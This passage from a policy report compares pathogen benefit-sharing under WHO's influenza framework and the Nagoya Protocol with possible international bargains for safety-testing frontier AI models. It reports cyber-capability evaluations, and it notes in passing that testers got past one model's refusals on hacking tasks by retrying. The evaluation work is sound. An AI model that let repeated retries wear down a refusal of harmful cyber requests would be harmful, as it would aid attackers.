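Europe would start far behind the United States and China, which control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power. Nine days before the order, the European Commission had proposed a package for chips, cloud computing and AI that would involve an estimated €422 billion of investment over ten years, but it had not confirmed how this would be funded. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, questioned whether closing a small gap in capability would justify the cost of a race. She suggested smaller, more efficient models and alliances with like-minded countries. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada and Singapore.

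Sovereign AI would help safety testers only indirectly. Testing a German model would not show whether Claude Mythos could break into German banks, but engineers who had trained a German model would know more about how to test others. A government with a usable model of its own would also have less to fear from losing access to a foreign one. Few poorer countries could afford to build a frontier model, so shared computing power and trained evaluators would be more realistic for them.

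### Bargaining together and refusing conditions

Many of the faults in the American deals come from negotiating one country at a time. When countries pool benefits, as under the PIP Framework, no single donor can punish one of them by withdrawing its share. Pooling also makes the terms easier to compare, whereas a government negotiating alone may not know what to ask for if it cannot see what its neighbour got. The State Department posted five of the health agreements online only briefly in March 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Human Rights Assessment of the 2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements* (2026), and Public Citizen has sued for the release of more.

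The benefits can also be larger. In the unfinished talks on WHO's wider pathogen-sharing system, African governments have proposed that the system receive 20% of production in an emergency, half donated and half sold at cost. Only three of the seven signed specimen agreements that Public Citizen compared improved on the weak benefits in the template.

But poorer countries need to stay united to get such terms. Countries that have signed American specimen agreements are also negotiating through the African group in the WHO talks, and the South Centre fears that these side deals will weaken the group's bargaining position. Under the American template, a country's part in any multilateral arrangement must not interfere with its duties under the bilateral deal. A collective agreement on AI testing would face a similar risk if a host country offered some members early access in return for accepting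 weaker terms. Members could agree to publish any side deals and refuse conditions that weaken the common contract.

The health deals also suggest that countries can do better by rejecting particular conditions than by rejecting a whole deal. Kenya and Tanzania signed memorandums but say they made no specimen agreement, and Zambia kept its funding after the clauses it opposed were removed. Zimbabwe refused outright but has still received lenacapavir, a new HIV prevention drug that the United States helps to supply.

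A country that refused every condition on AI testing might do worse than Indonesia, which had virus samples that other countries needed, or Zambia, which has copper. If Kenya walked away from talks over an American model, the developer could release the model anyway. Kenyans would still face its dangers, but their institute would not have tested it and their hospitals would have no help defending against it. Kenya could more safely refuse demands unrelated to testing, such as access to medical records, if it had something else that the developer or the American government wanted.

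## What each country can offer in return

Few countries have anything to offer in an AI bargain like the virus samples Indonesia held in 2006. Indonesia lacked vaccine, but it had samples that the richer countries with vaccine factories needed. The countries that host the leading AI developers hold both the models and most of the benefits that a bargain might share. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for frontier AI, reports that all fifty of the top-ranked general-purpose models come from those two countries.

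The table compares Indonesia's position with that of a developer whose closed model a foreign institute wants to test.

| | Flu samples in 2006 | A closed American model in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the resource | Indonesia | The developer, though its government can forbid access |
| Who wants it | WHO, richer governments and vaccine makers | AI safety institutes in other countries |
| What the holder lacks | Vaccine, and factories to make it | Chips, energy and customers, which only some countries can supply |
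| What happens without a deal | Scientists may miss a dangerous mutation, and Indonesia still has no vaccine | The developer releases the model anyway, and the institute can test only what customers get |

Who can set the terms depends mostly on what each side risks if they fail to agree (last row). Indonesia and the richer countries both faced a greater risk from a pandemic without an agreement, so both had a reason to keep negotiating. An American developer that turns away Kenya's institute risks far less. It misses any faults the institute would have found, but it cannot know how much that matters until somebody does the testing.

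### Paying for access to a frontier model

A country without frontier models has to offer something to whoever can refuse it access. For an American model, these are the developer, which wants revenue and computing power, and the American government, which can overrule the developer and cares more about security.

A country's most obvious offer is permission to sell in its market. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a place that hosts no frontier developer but has some leverage, through its market, regional influence or regulation, over how companies deploy models. The EU has used its leverage to create a legal duty through the AI Act. India, another large market, could pass a similar law or negotiate instead. Kenya's market is probably too small for the threat of closing it to persuade companies.

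A government can also use its own spending to bargain for access. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that middle powers should negotiate national agreements with AI developers so that their ministries and companies do not have to rely on standard subscriptions. His concern is secure supply, but such an agreement could also include the right to test each new model before hospitals and tax offices start using it. The government should ask for this before it signs, because once its offices depend on one developer's product, switching may hurt the government more than the developer.

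A country can offer to accept another institute's test results instead of requiring a separate test. This saves the developer money only if the country could otherwise have insisted on its own test. The EU can do so, which gives its offer some value, but a developer could refuse a test by Kenya anyway. If more countries passed laws requiring tests, a single result that all of them accepted would be much more valuable to developers.

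Chips are the strongest offer a country can make, but few countries have them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, which gives the Netherlands leverage, according to the British think tank Chatham House. According to an April 2026 article in Lawfare, South Korea and Japan also have leverage because they control memory chips and manufacturing equipment that AI systems need. Belfield argues that allies of the United States have leverage because it needs their resources. They could threaten to put their chips, energy and engineers into a joint AI project that excludes the United States.

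He concedes that this threat is not very credible, because the East Asian allies rely on the United States to defend them against China. American export rules also cover some chip-making equipment that foreign companies make with American technology, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*. The Dutch government therefore does not fully control the equipment it would withhold. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan, who used to lead policy work at UK AISI, interviewed former American and Dutch officials to examine whether controlling such bottlenecks brings any leverage.

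Threatening to withhold key exports is out of proportion to a request to test AI models for safety. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, points out that states use their control of such chokepoints by granting or refusing export licences. A government prepared to block sales of lithography machines would probably want more in return than a few weeks of testing, such as guaranteed use of the best models.

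Energy and building sites are easier to trade. Chatham House thinks energy could plausibly be the main limit on AI by 2030, even in the United States, and that it may be the middle powers' best source of leverage. The Gulf states have cheap fossil fuels, while Sweden, Canada and Finland have cool climates that reduce the energy a data centre needs. A government could write testing rights into its agreement with a developer that wants to build there. But developers can use competing offers to bargain for better terms, so countries would do better to agree on a common clause. Hosting the servers would not guarantee access to the models, because the developer would still decide who could log in.

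Almost any country could offer to test models in its local languages. Kenya, for example, could cheaply run Swahili tests that a company in California would struggle to do well. The developer would have to let someone test the model to get the results, but it could hire Kenyan contractors instead of working with the country's testing institute. Countries could also offer reports of fraud or cyberattacks that criminals had carried out with the model. These would be harder for the developer to get elsewhere, since banks and police may share them only with their own government.

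Data can be worth a lot when nobody else has it. Ukraine announced it would share millions of drone videos and battlefield datasets with companies and allied countries to train AI models, according to AllMind AI's *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*. Ukraine kept control of the footage, so it may be able to stop sharing if its partners stop cooperating. The arrangement concerns military AI rather than safety tests, and few countries have data this hard to get elsewhere.

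Non-proliferation commitments would interest the American government more than the developer. A country might promise to stop chip smuggling, guard any model weights in its data centres or prosecute people who misuse a model. Such promises are worth most from a country with large data centres or a busy trade in chips. A promise never to build a frontier model would be worth little from a country with neither, because nobody expects it to build one.

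A country should settle what it will get in return before it contributes anything. During the Second World War, Britain and Canada gave research and some of their scientists to the American atomic bomb project. Belfield notes that the United States excluded them from decisions and denied them access to the bomb after the war. Leicht, in *A roadmap for AI middle powers*, thinks a middle power may need to contribute something so important that a great power cannot exploit the middle power's dependence on foreign models and chips. Most poorer countries have nothing that important to contribute. They could offer tests, incident reports and modest sums of money, which would be worth more if several countries offered them together.

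### Splitting the cost between countries

Suppose giving an outside institute proper access costs a developer 20 units in engineers' time, computing power and extra security, and ten countries would each value the results at 3. No country would pay the 20 alone, but the results are worth 30 to the ten together. If they split the cost equally, each pays 2 for results it values at 3.

A safety test also helps countries that did not pay for it, especially if they can read the results and the developer repairs the faults in every version it sells. If ten countries agree to share the cost of a test worth 3 to each and one drops out, the other nine pay about 2.2 each and still gain a little, while the tenth gets the full 3 for nothing. Every country would therefore prefer to let the others pay. The deal can survive three dropouts, because the remaining seven pay about 2.9 each. If a fourth leaves,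 the last six would have to pay about 3.3 each, which is more than the test is worth to them, so it does not take place.

One solution is a contract that takes effect only when all ten countries have signed. A country that refuses gets nothing, so it does better by signing. However, the last country to sign could demand a discount, because the other nine cannot proceed without it. If the contract needed only eight signatures, no single country could block it, but two could benefit without paying.

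Withholding the confidential test report from countries that do not contribute may not be enough to make them contribute. Suppose each of ten countries gains 2 units of value from repairs to the model and 1 from the report, and each is asked to contribute 2. If the other nine contribute, a country that refuses still gains 2 from the repairs. A country that joins them gains 3 but contributes 2, for a net gain of 1. Withholding the report would work only if the report were worth more to each country than its contribution.

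The countries need not pay equal shares. If Kenya paid 0.5, the other nine would pay about 2.2 each and still be better off. Flu vaccine makers already divide their yearly payment to WHO unequally.

This result depends on the invented cost of 20. If the developer valued the faults testers found at 5, it would need only 15 from the countries, and five of them could just cover that. But if the American government thought foreign testing created a security risk equivalent to another 40, the total cost would be 60. The ten countries together value the results at only 30, so they could not reach a deal however they divided the cost. Tighter security during the test might then do more to make a deal possible than a larger payment.

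### Opening the models of a newer AI industry

The influenza case fits better when other countries want to test models from a newer AI industry. The host country then has models that others want to examine, and it lacks things they can supply. France and Canada come close to this position. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada train and release general-purpose models, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* places both companies below the frontier in estimated computing power.

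An Indian company might, for example, be about to release a closed model that is good at finding flaws in software. American and British institutes would want to test it because attackers could use it against their banks. Indian banks would want early use of a stronger American model to find flaws in their own software before attackers do, and the company would want more computing power. Without a deal, neither side would get what it needed, as in 2006. The institutes would not know what the model could do, and the Indian side would not get the stronger model or the computing power.

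Foreign institutes may not offer much for access to a model well behind the frontier, since it adds little danger if better models are already available. Weak safeguards are one reason to test it anyway. For example, CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI compared it with.

Offering computing power is risky because the company could use it to train a more dangerous model. The provider could limit the computing power to tests and repairs on its own servers, or offer defensive tools instead. These are safer to give, but a model that finds security flaws for a bank can also find them for an attacker.

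A trade with China would be the hardest to arrange. Chinese developers are the closest rivals to the American ones, so other countries have a strong interest in testing their models. China is also short of computing power, but the United States has restricted its supply of chips and would be reluctant to provide computing power in return for a test. Brookings notes that in 2025 the American government required a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and later reversed the decision. The restrictions can therefore change, but the United States may still be unwilling to relax them in return for safety testing. Many Chinese models can be tested without such a trade because their developers publish the weights.

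### How sequence data weakened the flu contracts

The holder of a resource can ask for something in return only if others cannot get that resource, or a good enough copy, elsewhere. Influenza viruses have become easier to copy because laboratories share their sequence data through online databases such as GenBank and GISAID. The PIP Framework's contracts cover physical samples but not this data. *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* (Hampton, 2023) describes how scientists used shared sequences during the COVID-19 pandemic to start developing medical products before they could get physical samples. A company that made a flu vaccine this way might never need a sample from WHO's laboratories, and so never have to promise WHO any doses.

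For influenza, the loophole is still fairly small. Hampton reports that by 2023 all the major flu vaccine makers had signed contracts with WHO, which apply even if a company later works entirely from sequence data. The risk comes from new manufacturers that never need a sample. Strobeyko writes in *When science meets sovereignty* that companies using flu sequence data may also have to pay the yearly contribution, but that WHO relies on them to report that use.

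The gap is larger in biodiversity law, because the Convention on Biological Diversity and the Nagoya Protocol apply only to physical material, not to genetic sequence data. Some countries have tried to close the gap with their own laws, as Brazil did in 2015, but companies can look for comparable data from a country with easier terms. In 2024 the convention's members invited larger companies that benefit from sequence data to pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue into a new fund, the Cali Fund, though the invitation is not legally binding.

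Charging for each use would be difficult because people can copy and alter sequence data without anyone noticing. Hampton sees this as another reason to separate access from benefits. Strobeyko would keep the data open but attach obligations to later steps that are easier to detect, such as publishing research, filing a patent or selling a product.

### Testing open-weight models without permission

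Sequence data, which can be copied, weakened the bargaining position of poorer countries with virus samples to offer. Copying has shifted power the other way in AI, where published model weights weaken the position of developers and help foreign evaluators, who can test a model, fine-tune it and remove its safeguards without the developer's permission.

Testing open-weight models can also be cheap. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the cost of long simulated cyberattacks. At advertised prices, one run cost about US$1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro and US$85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5, so ten runs would cost Kenya's institute about US$12 or US$850, respectively. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused AISI's shorter hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by retrying a few times.

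How well open models can substitute for closed ones depends on how far they trail them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding the first publicly available closed model to have matched each open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives an average gap of about four months. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

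The gap between open and closed models looks wider for hacking skills. AISI put it at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis by Barry for Epoch AI, gave a similar figure in October. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. These figures depend on the tests used and on which models were new at the time. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so open models could be further behind the best unreleased ones.

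An institute can use open models to train its staff and to estimate what closed models could do some months ago. But it cannot use them to check the safeguards on a particular closed model or find that model's faults before release. A sudden advance could also surprise it. AISI warned that its July result did not predict whether open models would match the jump in hacking skills it saw in Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April.

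A joint British and American test of an earlier Moonshot model gives an idea of what developers' permission still adds. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) in July, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models reached 28.5. The institutes had tested the American closed models with safeguards switched off, in versions unavailable to the public. Another country's institute could repeat the test on Kimi K3 once the weights were out, but it would need the American developers' help to repeat the comparison.

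A company may be able to build a more dangerous model than the one whose weights it publishes. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and says this reduced the model's hacking skills, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The published model may be safer, but foreign institutes cannot test whether Moonshot has a more capable version that it has not published.

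Attackers also get an open model's weights on the same day as testers. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about US$1,000 each by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. A country that relies on open models gets no warning before criminals can use such a model. *Sovereign by necessity?* warns that a state could lose access to the best models for its own defence while attackers use open ones that are nearly as good.

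The supply of open models is not guaranteed. Leicht questions whether Chinese companies will keep publishing strong models once other countries depend on them, and Mozilla reports that the American government debated a ban on open weights in 2026 but decided against it. If the supply stopped, institutes could keep testing the models they had already downloaded, but these would fall further behind newer models each month. While open models remain available, countries can more easily refuse a bad offer. A country that can test an open model for a few dollars has less reason to offer a closed developer something in return for general knowledge of what AI can do. It would still have reason to bargain for a look at that developer's own safeguards and for time to prepare before the model's release.

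## Whether benefits promised in contracts arrive

A country with something valuable to offer can still lose out if it delivers first and the other side never does. Under the PIP Framework, a vaccine maker gets a virus sample now but owes its doses only once a pandemic begins. By then its own government and its paying customers will want the same doses. Hampton and colleagues call the promised supply a virtual stockpile because none of it exists before a pandemic.

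### Who can enforce the promises

In *Access by Design, Benefits if Convenient*, Rourke (2019) examined whether the framework would work as intended during a pandemic. She analysed the framework, its standard contracts and other writing about them, so her evidence concerns what the documents oblige companies to do, not what companies would do in a pandemic.

Rourke found that there is no direct contract between the country that supplies a virus and the company that uses it. The country consents to WHO passing the virus on, and the company makes its promises to WHO. If Vietnam supplied a virus and a manufacturer then failed to deliver the vaccine it had promised, Vietnam would have no contract to enforce and could only ask WHO to act. Rourke concluded that the contracts secure viruses for WHO and for companies but may fail to secure "tangible benefits" for the countries that supply them. She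 wanted governments to fix this before a pandemic tested the framework.

Countries have no direct contract with manufacturers partly because the benefits are pooled. Pooling saves countries from negotiating with each manufacturer, but it leaves them all relying on WHO to enforce the promises. Hampton reports doubts about whether WHO has as much bargaining power as governments expected when they made it the intermediary.

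Countries do not always provide access either. WHO's figures for 2022 show that only four of the seven countries with human cases of animal flu shared those viruses with its laboratories. But a country that withholds a virus can still use it to bargain, and it loses that leverage once it shares the virus because it cannot take it back.

### What companies have signed

In a January 2026 collection by Morich and colleagues, Adam Strobeyko reviewed the signed contracts and found that they share a legal core but differ in many terms. Some terms are in confidential "term sheets" attached to the contracts, so a country cannot easily work out what it would receive.

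Many vaccine makers have promised WHO 10% of their pandemic production, with 8% donated and 2% reserved for WHO to buy at affordable prices. The table applies this package to a company that makes 500 million doses and compares it with the first two options in the model contract.

| Terms | Donated | Reserved for WHO to buy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model contract, 10% for each option | 50 million | 50 million | 100 million |
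| Model contract, 5% for each option | 25 million | 25 million | 50 million |
| Common signed package, 8% and 2% | 40 million | 10 million | 50 million |

The common package provides half as many doses as the model contract's main terms, although most of the package's doses are free. The 2% it reserves is also below 5%, the bottom of the model's range for reserved doses. Strobeyko still considers the package arguably consistent with the model, which leaves room for negotiation.

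WHO would have to raise the money to buy the 10 million reserved doses. *Pandemic Influenza Vaccines* (Rockman, Laurie and Barr, 2020) points out that people may need more than one dose of some bird flu vaccines. If everyone needed two, the 50 million doses would protect 25 million people. The doses would also arrive gradually. If the factory took a year to make its 500 million doses at a steady rate, WHO would have received 10 million free doses after three months and could have bought another 2.5 million.

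The company might not have to deliver any of the promised doses. Many commercial contracts contain a force majeure clause, which excuses a party from its obligations after an extraordinary event, such as a war or earthquake. According to Strobeyko, Rourke found broad, confidential force majeure clauses in contracts with manufacturers, and some of them counted pandemic influenza as such an event. Under those clauses, the same pandemic that required a company to supply doses could also excuse it from supplying them.

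A manufacturer has good reason to want some protection, since flu might keep half its workers at home or a government might seize its stock. But a narrower clause could excuse the company only while such a problem prevented delivery. Listing the pandemic itself goes much further, because a company might be able to use the clause even while its factory was running normally. Nobody knows whether a company would do so, and the confidentiality of the contracts makes it hard for outsiders to tell how many could.

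The rules for settling disputes vary too. The contract with the manufacturer Denka Seiken provides for arbitration in Geneva under International Chamber of Commerce rules. Other contracts start with conciliation, in which a third party helps the two sides reach a settlement but cannot impose one. Some of these move to arbitration if conciliation fails. Some contracts give little detail about which law applies. A ruling that took a year would come too late for people who needed the vaccine during the first wave.

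### What reached poorer countries in 2009

The 2009 H1N1 swine flu pandemic came two years before the framework, so it gives an idea of what happens without contracts. Laboratories identified the first cases in Mexico and California in April, and the first vaccines became available in the United States in October, according to *US Public Support for Vaccine Donation to Poorer Countries*. WHO's director-general called for fair access for all countries, and the Gates Foundation proposed that poorer countries get vaccine in the same timeframe as richer ones.

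The United States pledged to donate to WHO 10% of the vaccine it bought, the same share that many manufacturers now promise under the PIP Framework. A few months later, production problems caused a shortage, and the American health secretary said the country would not donate the vaccine until all at-risk Americans had access to it. *The Race for COVID-19 Vaccines* treats this as an early case of the vaccine nationalism seen again during COVID-19.

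WHO found 95 countries eligible for donated vaccine because they could neither make nor afford it, according to *The Lao Experience in Deploying Influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 Vaccine*. *PIPDeploy* reports that WHO helped deliver more than 78 million doses to 77 countries between June 2009 and October 2010. Later reviews criticised how long the vaccine took to reach the people who needed it.

Africa received about 32 million of these doses, most after June 2010, a year after WHO declared the pandemic. *The operational impact of deploying SARS-CoV-2 vaccines* reports that African countries used 62% of the doses and reached about 1% of the region's people. *The potential effects of deploying SARS-Cov-2 vaccines on cold storage capacity* reports that countries that answered a survey after the pandemic had vaccinated only 16.7% of the groups they were trying to protect.

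Rich countries' buying contributed to the delay, but both papers on Africa attribute it largely to difficulties in deploying and delivering H1N1 vaccines, which WHO had cleared for purchase from November 2009. A country needs a regulator to approve the vaccine, cold storage to keep it usable and staff to give the injections. Without these, vaccines can go to waste even if every manufacturer delivers the doses it promised.

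Manufacturers could supply far more pandemic flu vaccine today than in 2009. Rockman and colleagues, two of whom worked for the vaccine maker Seqirus, estimate that annual capacity rose from 2.7 billion doses that year to 6.4 billion in 2019. Production has also spread, particularly in Asia and South America, so fewer countries would depend on a handful of factories. But preparing and testing a suitable strain takes about three to six months before full-scale production can start, so many countries would still have no vaccine during the first wave.

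### What the yearly payments have bought

Companies owe the framework's yearly partnership contributions whether or not there is a pandemic, and they have paid nearly all of them. In the January 2026 collection, Suerie Moon reports that WHO has received 97% of the money it expected since 2012, and that the yearly amount due rose to US$33.7 million in 2025. Payments often come late. WHO received only 52% of the 2022 contributions in the year it sent the invoices, but by mid-2023 it had collected at least 97% of the contributions for each year from 2013 to 2021.

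Some of this money goes towards the problems that delayed vaccination in 2009. WHO's progress report for January 2022 to June 2023 lists 50 laboratory training activities for 83 countries. By 2022, all 48 countries that received money for regulatory work had a regulatory approach for pandemic products, up from 41 a year earlier. The head of Egypt's drug regulator credits the framework's support with helping the agency become the first in Africa to reach WHO's third level of maturity for both vaccines and medicines. WHO chose to publish his praise, so it is weaker evidence than an outside review.

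The benefits also help maintain access. During the same 18 months, 104 countries used a WHO shipping fund to send 328 consignments of flu viruses or patient samples to the WHO's specialist laboratories. A country that wanted to share might otherwise have lacked the money or trained staff to do it.

Recent benefits have been modest but practical. According to WHO's *PIP Update July-December 2025* (2026), the contributions supported pandemic training and exercises at five hospitals in Bhutan for more than 140 health workers and others. In Myanmar, the national influenza centre received staff support and help with genetic sequencing. By June 2023, WHO also held US$76.7 million in reserve for pandemic response, so part of the emergency benefit is already funded.

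These payments are reliable partly because companies sell seasonal flu vaccine every year. Moon cites an estimate of US$9 billion for that market in 2025. Companies working on a disease that has not yet caused an outbreak may have no sales, so the same system is hard to extend to other diseases. Leading AI developers are better able to pay because they have customers year-round.

### Voluntary payment for sequence data

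The Cali Fund for sequence data has had far less success with voluntary payments. When it opened in February 2025, its designers had said it might raise US$1 billion a year. By 20 October 2026 it had received US$7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The money came from two British companies, Prozomix (US$5,000) and TierraViva AI (US$1,000), and a Belgian company, E-BIOM (US$1,085). Two others had pledged a total of US$3,571.

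Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a think tank in Paris, said that a company may ask why it should pay when its competitors do not. An adviser at the environmental group Plant-for-the-Planet said that no country had passed, or was discussing, a law encouraging companies to contribute. Companies also want safeguards on how the fund spends their money and assurance that a country will not charge them again for the same data.

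The drug industry objects to the fund's design. Guilherme Cintra of the International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations said that the fund overlaps with existing law and rests on inaccurate assumptions about how companies use data to discover medicines. *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) cites documents in which the federation calls for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale. Companies that dislike a voluntary scheme can refuse to pay while they lobby to change it.

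Governments discussed the fund at a biodiversity summit in Armenia in October 2026. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, a draft decision by the summit's president, kept the suggested payment rates and supported temporary certificates for companies that contribute. It would have allowed early payouts only once the fund held US$150 million, more than 21,000 times what it had collected. Landry thought it was too soon to call the fund a failure because governments could still create stronger incentives.

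An older scheme for crops also raised little from the companies that used it. The benefit-sharing fund under the international treaty on plant genetic resources raised US$36.9 million between 2009 and mid-2025, mostly from European governments. Moon reports that only US$0.8 million of this came from the profits of users who had developed new crop varieties.

Unlike most companies that use sequence data, flu vaccine makers are few enough for WHO to invoice each one, and they need new viruses from its laboratories every year, which may explain why they pay. A company that downloads gene sequences from a public database can keep doing so whether or not it pays. An AI bargain would be closer to the flu system, because only a few well-known companies develop frontier models. But a developer that can sell its model without foreign testing would have less reason to keep paying than a vaccine maker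 that needs the next virus.

### Flexible terms and firmer promises

WHO had reason to accept loose contracts, because it would get no vaccine from strict ones that companies refused to sign. Strobeyko argues that some flexibility makes agreements workable and attractive to companies and universities. By 2022, 14 of the 32 flu vaccine and antiviral makers that WHO counted had signed, including most of the largest vaccine makers.

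WHO can be promised more vaccine if it asks each company for less. In a hypothetical example, if WHO insisted on 20% of each company's doses and companies making 40% of the world's doses signed, it would be promised 8% of all doses. If it accepted 10% and companies making 90% signed, it would be promised 9%. The second deal is better only if companies are about as likely to keep their promises under it. If its looser terms cut the chance of delivery to 50%, WHO could expect 4.5%.

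Strobeyko would therefore keep flexibility over what companies provide but standardise the terms that determine whether they have to provide it. He proposes several changes for the contracts that WHO's members are negotiating under the 2025 Pandemic Agreement:

- Put the force majeure clause in the main text, with examples of the events it covers and a procedure for using it. A pandemic emergency should not count as one of those events.
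- Remove confidentiality terms or limit them strictly.
- Use standard rules on liability, with some variation between types of manufacturer.
- Name the forum and the rules for arbitration in advance.
- Start most disputes with conciliation or mediation, and reserve stronger measures for bad faith or major breaches.

He thinks it is unrealistic to expect WHO to keep taking wealthy companies to arbitration. WHO could more easily suspend a company from the system or refuse to give it more material. This threat would be strongest before a pandemic, when the company still wanted new viruses. Once the company had the pandemic strain and a production line, it might care much less about losing access to the next sample than about its existing orders.

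These remedies remain proposals. A bloc that includes the African countries wants detailed standard contracts with stronger tracking of samples and firmer obligations for manufacturers. Richer countries tend to favour voluntary, flexible commitments. Another negotiating session ended without agreement in spring 2026, and negotiators planned to ask the World Health Assembly for more time, until May 2027 or an earlier special session, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Vaccines and Global Health* (2026).

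Companies can also provide some benefits before a crisis. On 18 May 2026 the drug company Roche and the Medicines Patent Pool, a UN-backed organisation, signed a licence to expand access to the flu treatment baloxavir marboxil in poorer countries. *MPP–Roche Voluntary Licence* (Menghaney and Baker, 2026) describes it as the pool's first agreement aimed at treatments for possible new pandemic threats. A licence gives other manufacturers time to prepare production before a pandemic, so that patients don't rely entirely on what one company decides to ship during the pandemic.

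Moon suggests charging for access to pathogens up front, perhaps through a yearly subscription, and collecting royalties later if a product sells. But most companies working on possible pandemic diseases are small and depend on public money, so she thinks governments would have to pay directly at first. Under the high seas treaty, which took effect in January 2026, governments also contribute first, and payments linked to the use of marine genetic resources can follow.

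### The chance of delivery in an AI bargain

Suppose an Indian company lets British testers examine a closed model before release, and Britain promises to provide computing power afterwards. The company loses 10 units by giving access, through staff time, security and the risk of a leak, and gains 30 units if the computing power arrives.

If the chance of delivery is *p*, the company's average gain is 30*p* − 10, where 30 is the value of the promised benefit and 10 is the loss from giving access. The company gains on average only if *p* is greater than one third. At a one-in-two chance it gains 5 on average, and at one in four it loses 2.5. In general, the chance of delivery has to exceed the loss from giving access divided by the value of the promised benefit.

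If delay makes a promised benefit less valuable, delivery must be more likely for the deal to be worthwhile. For example, Britain might promise Indian banks early use of a strong model to find flaws in their software. If this came a year late, criminals might already have an open-weight model that could find the same flaws. If the delay cut the benefit's value from 30 to 15, the chance of delivery would have to exceed two thirds.

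A high average chance of delivery can also be misleading if the failures come in a crisis. Suppose a benefit is worth 10 in an ordinary year and 90 in a crisis year, and one year in four is a crisis year. If the benefit always arrives, it is worth 30 a year on average. If the provider delivers in every ordinary year but never in a crisis, it keeps its promise 75% of the time, but the benefit is worth only 7.5 a year on average, less than the 10 lost by granting access. Promises of pandemic vaccine carry this risk, and a promise of emergency help after an AI-assisted cyberattack could fail in the same way.

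Delivering part of the benefit early helps a great deal. If the Indian company received a third of the computing power before testing began, that share, worth 10, would cover its costs even if nothing else arrived. An escrow deposit like the one Justen suggests would also help. If the company received a deposit worth 5 whenever Britain failed to deliver, the chance of delivery would have to exceed only one fifth for the company to expect a gain.

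Because a developer can pause a test on its own servers, the two sides could also exchange access and benefits gradually. The Indian company could open its model for five days, check that the first computing time had arrived, and then continue. The company could not take back what the testers had already learned, so the most revealing tests should come after that first delivery. Britain could also protect itself by withholding further computing time if the company closed the model early.

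Several of the benefits countries and developers might offer can arrive by the time the test ends, but others cannot.

| Benefit | When it can arrive |
|---|---|
| A yearly payment | Before testing starts |
| Computing power and staff training | Before or during the test |
| Use of a model for cyber defence | From the first day of the test |
| Reports of faults in the model | As testers find them |
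| Early access to a later model | When that model is ready |
| A share of future profits | Possibly years later |
| Help during an AI emergency | Only once the emergency begins |

A country bargaining with an unfamiliar partner should ask mainly for benefits that can arrive before or during the test. A government could still order the company to stop providing the defence service later, but hospitals could keep any repairs they had already made.

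Promises of help in an emergency could still be worth having if the contract dealt with the weaknesses in the flu agreements. If a developer promised to help Kenyan hospitals during a major cyberattack, the force majeure clause should not allow it to withhold that help because of a cyberattack. Kenya should also have the right to bring a claim itself, even if an international body signed the contract on its behalf. Otherwise it would have to wait for that body to act, just as a country that had shared a flu virus would have to wait for WHO.

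## Whether bargaining over benefits delays access

A country that provides a virus may worry that the promised benefits will never arrive, while the scientists waiting to study the virus worry that an argument over benefits will hold up the samples until they are no longer useful. Drug companies and some scientists say this delay has already happened under the Nagoya Protocol, which lets each country set its own conditions for sharing samples. WHO's member states are trying to agree on one set of terms for pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but they have missed their first deadline.

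### How the Nagoya Protocol works

The protocol took effect in October 2014. By August 2026, 141 UN member states had joined it, according to Geng and Yu. The United States is not a party to the protocol or to the biodiversity convention it supplements.

Each member decides whether to control access to its genetic resources. If it does, a foreign laboratory needs a contract and the consent of a national authority, just as a drug company collecting plants would.

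Each member of the protocol must also take steps to ensure that people within its borders obtained foreign material legally, and must name checkpoints, such as a research funder or patent office, to collect information about the material's origin. A European vaccine maker that used a virus without the source country's permission could therefore face legal trouble at home.

Lawyers generally read the protocol's definition of genetic resources as including human viruses, but Burci and Perron-Welch point out that the protocol has no specific rules for sharing pathogens. Under the protocol, governments should consider health emergencies when they write their national laws. If a specialised international agreement on access and benefit-sharing covers a resource and is consistent with the protocol's aims, that agreement applies instead.

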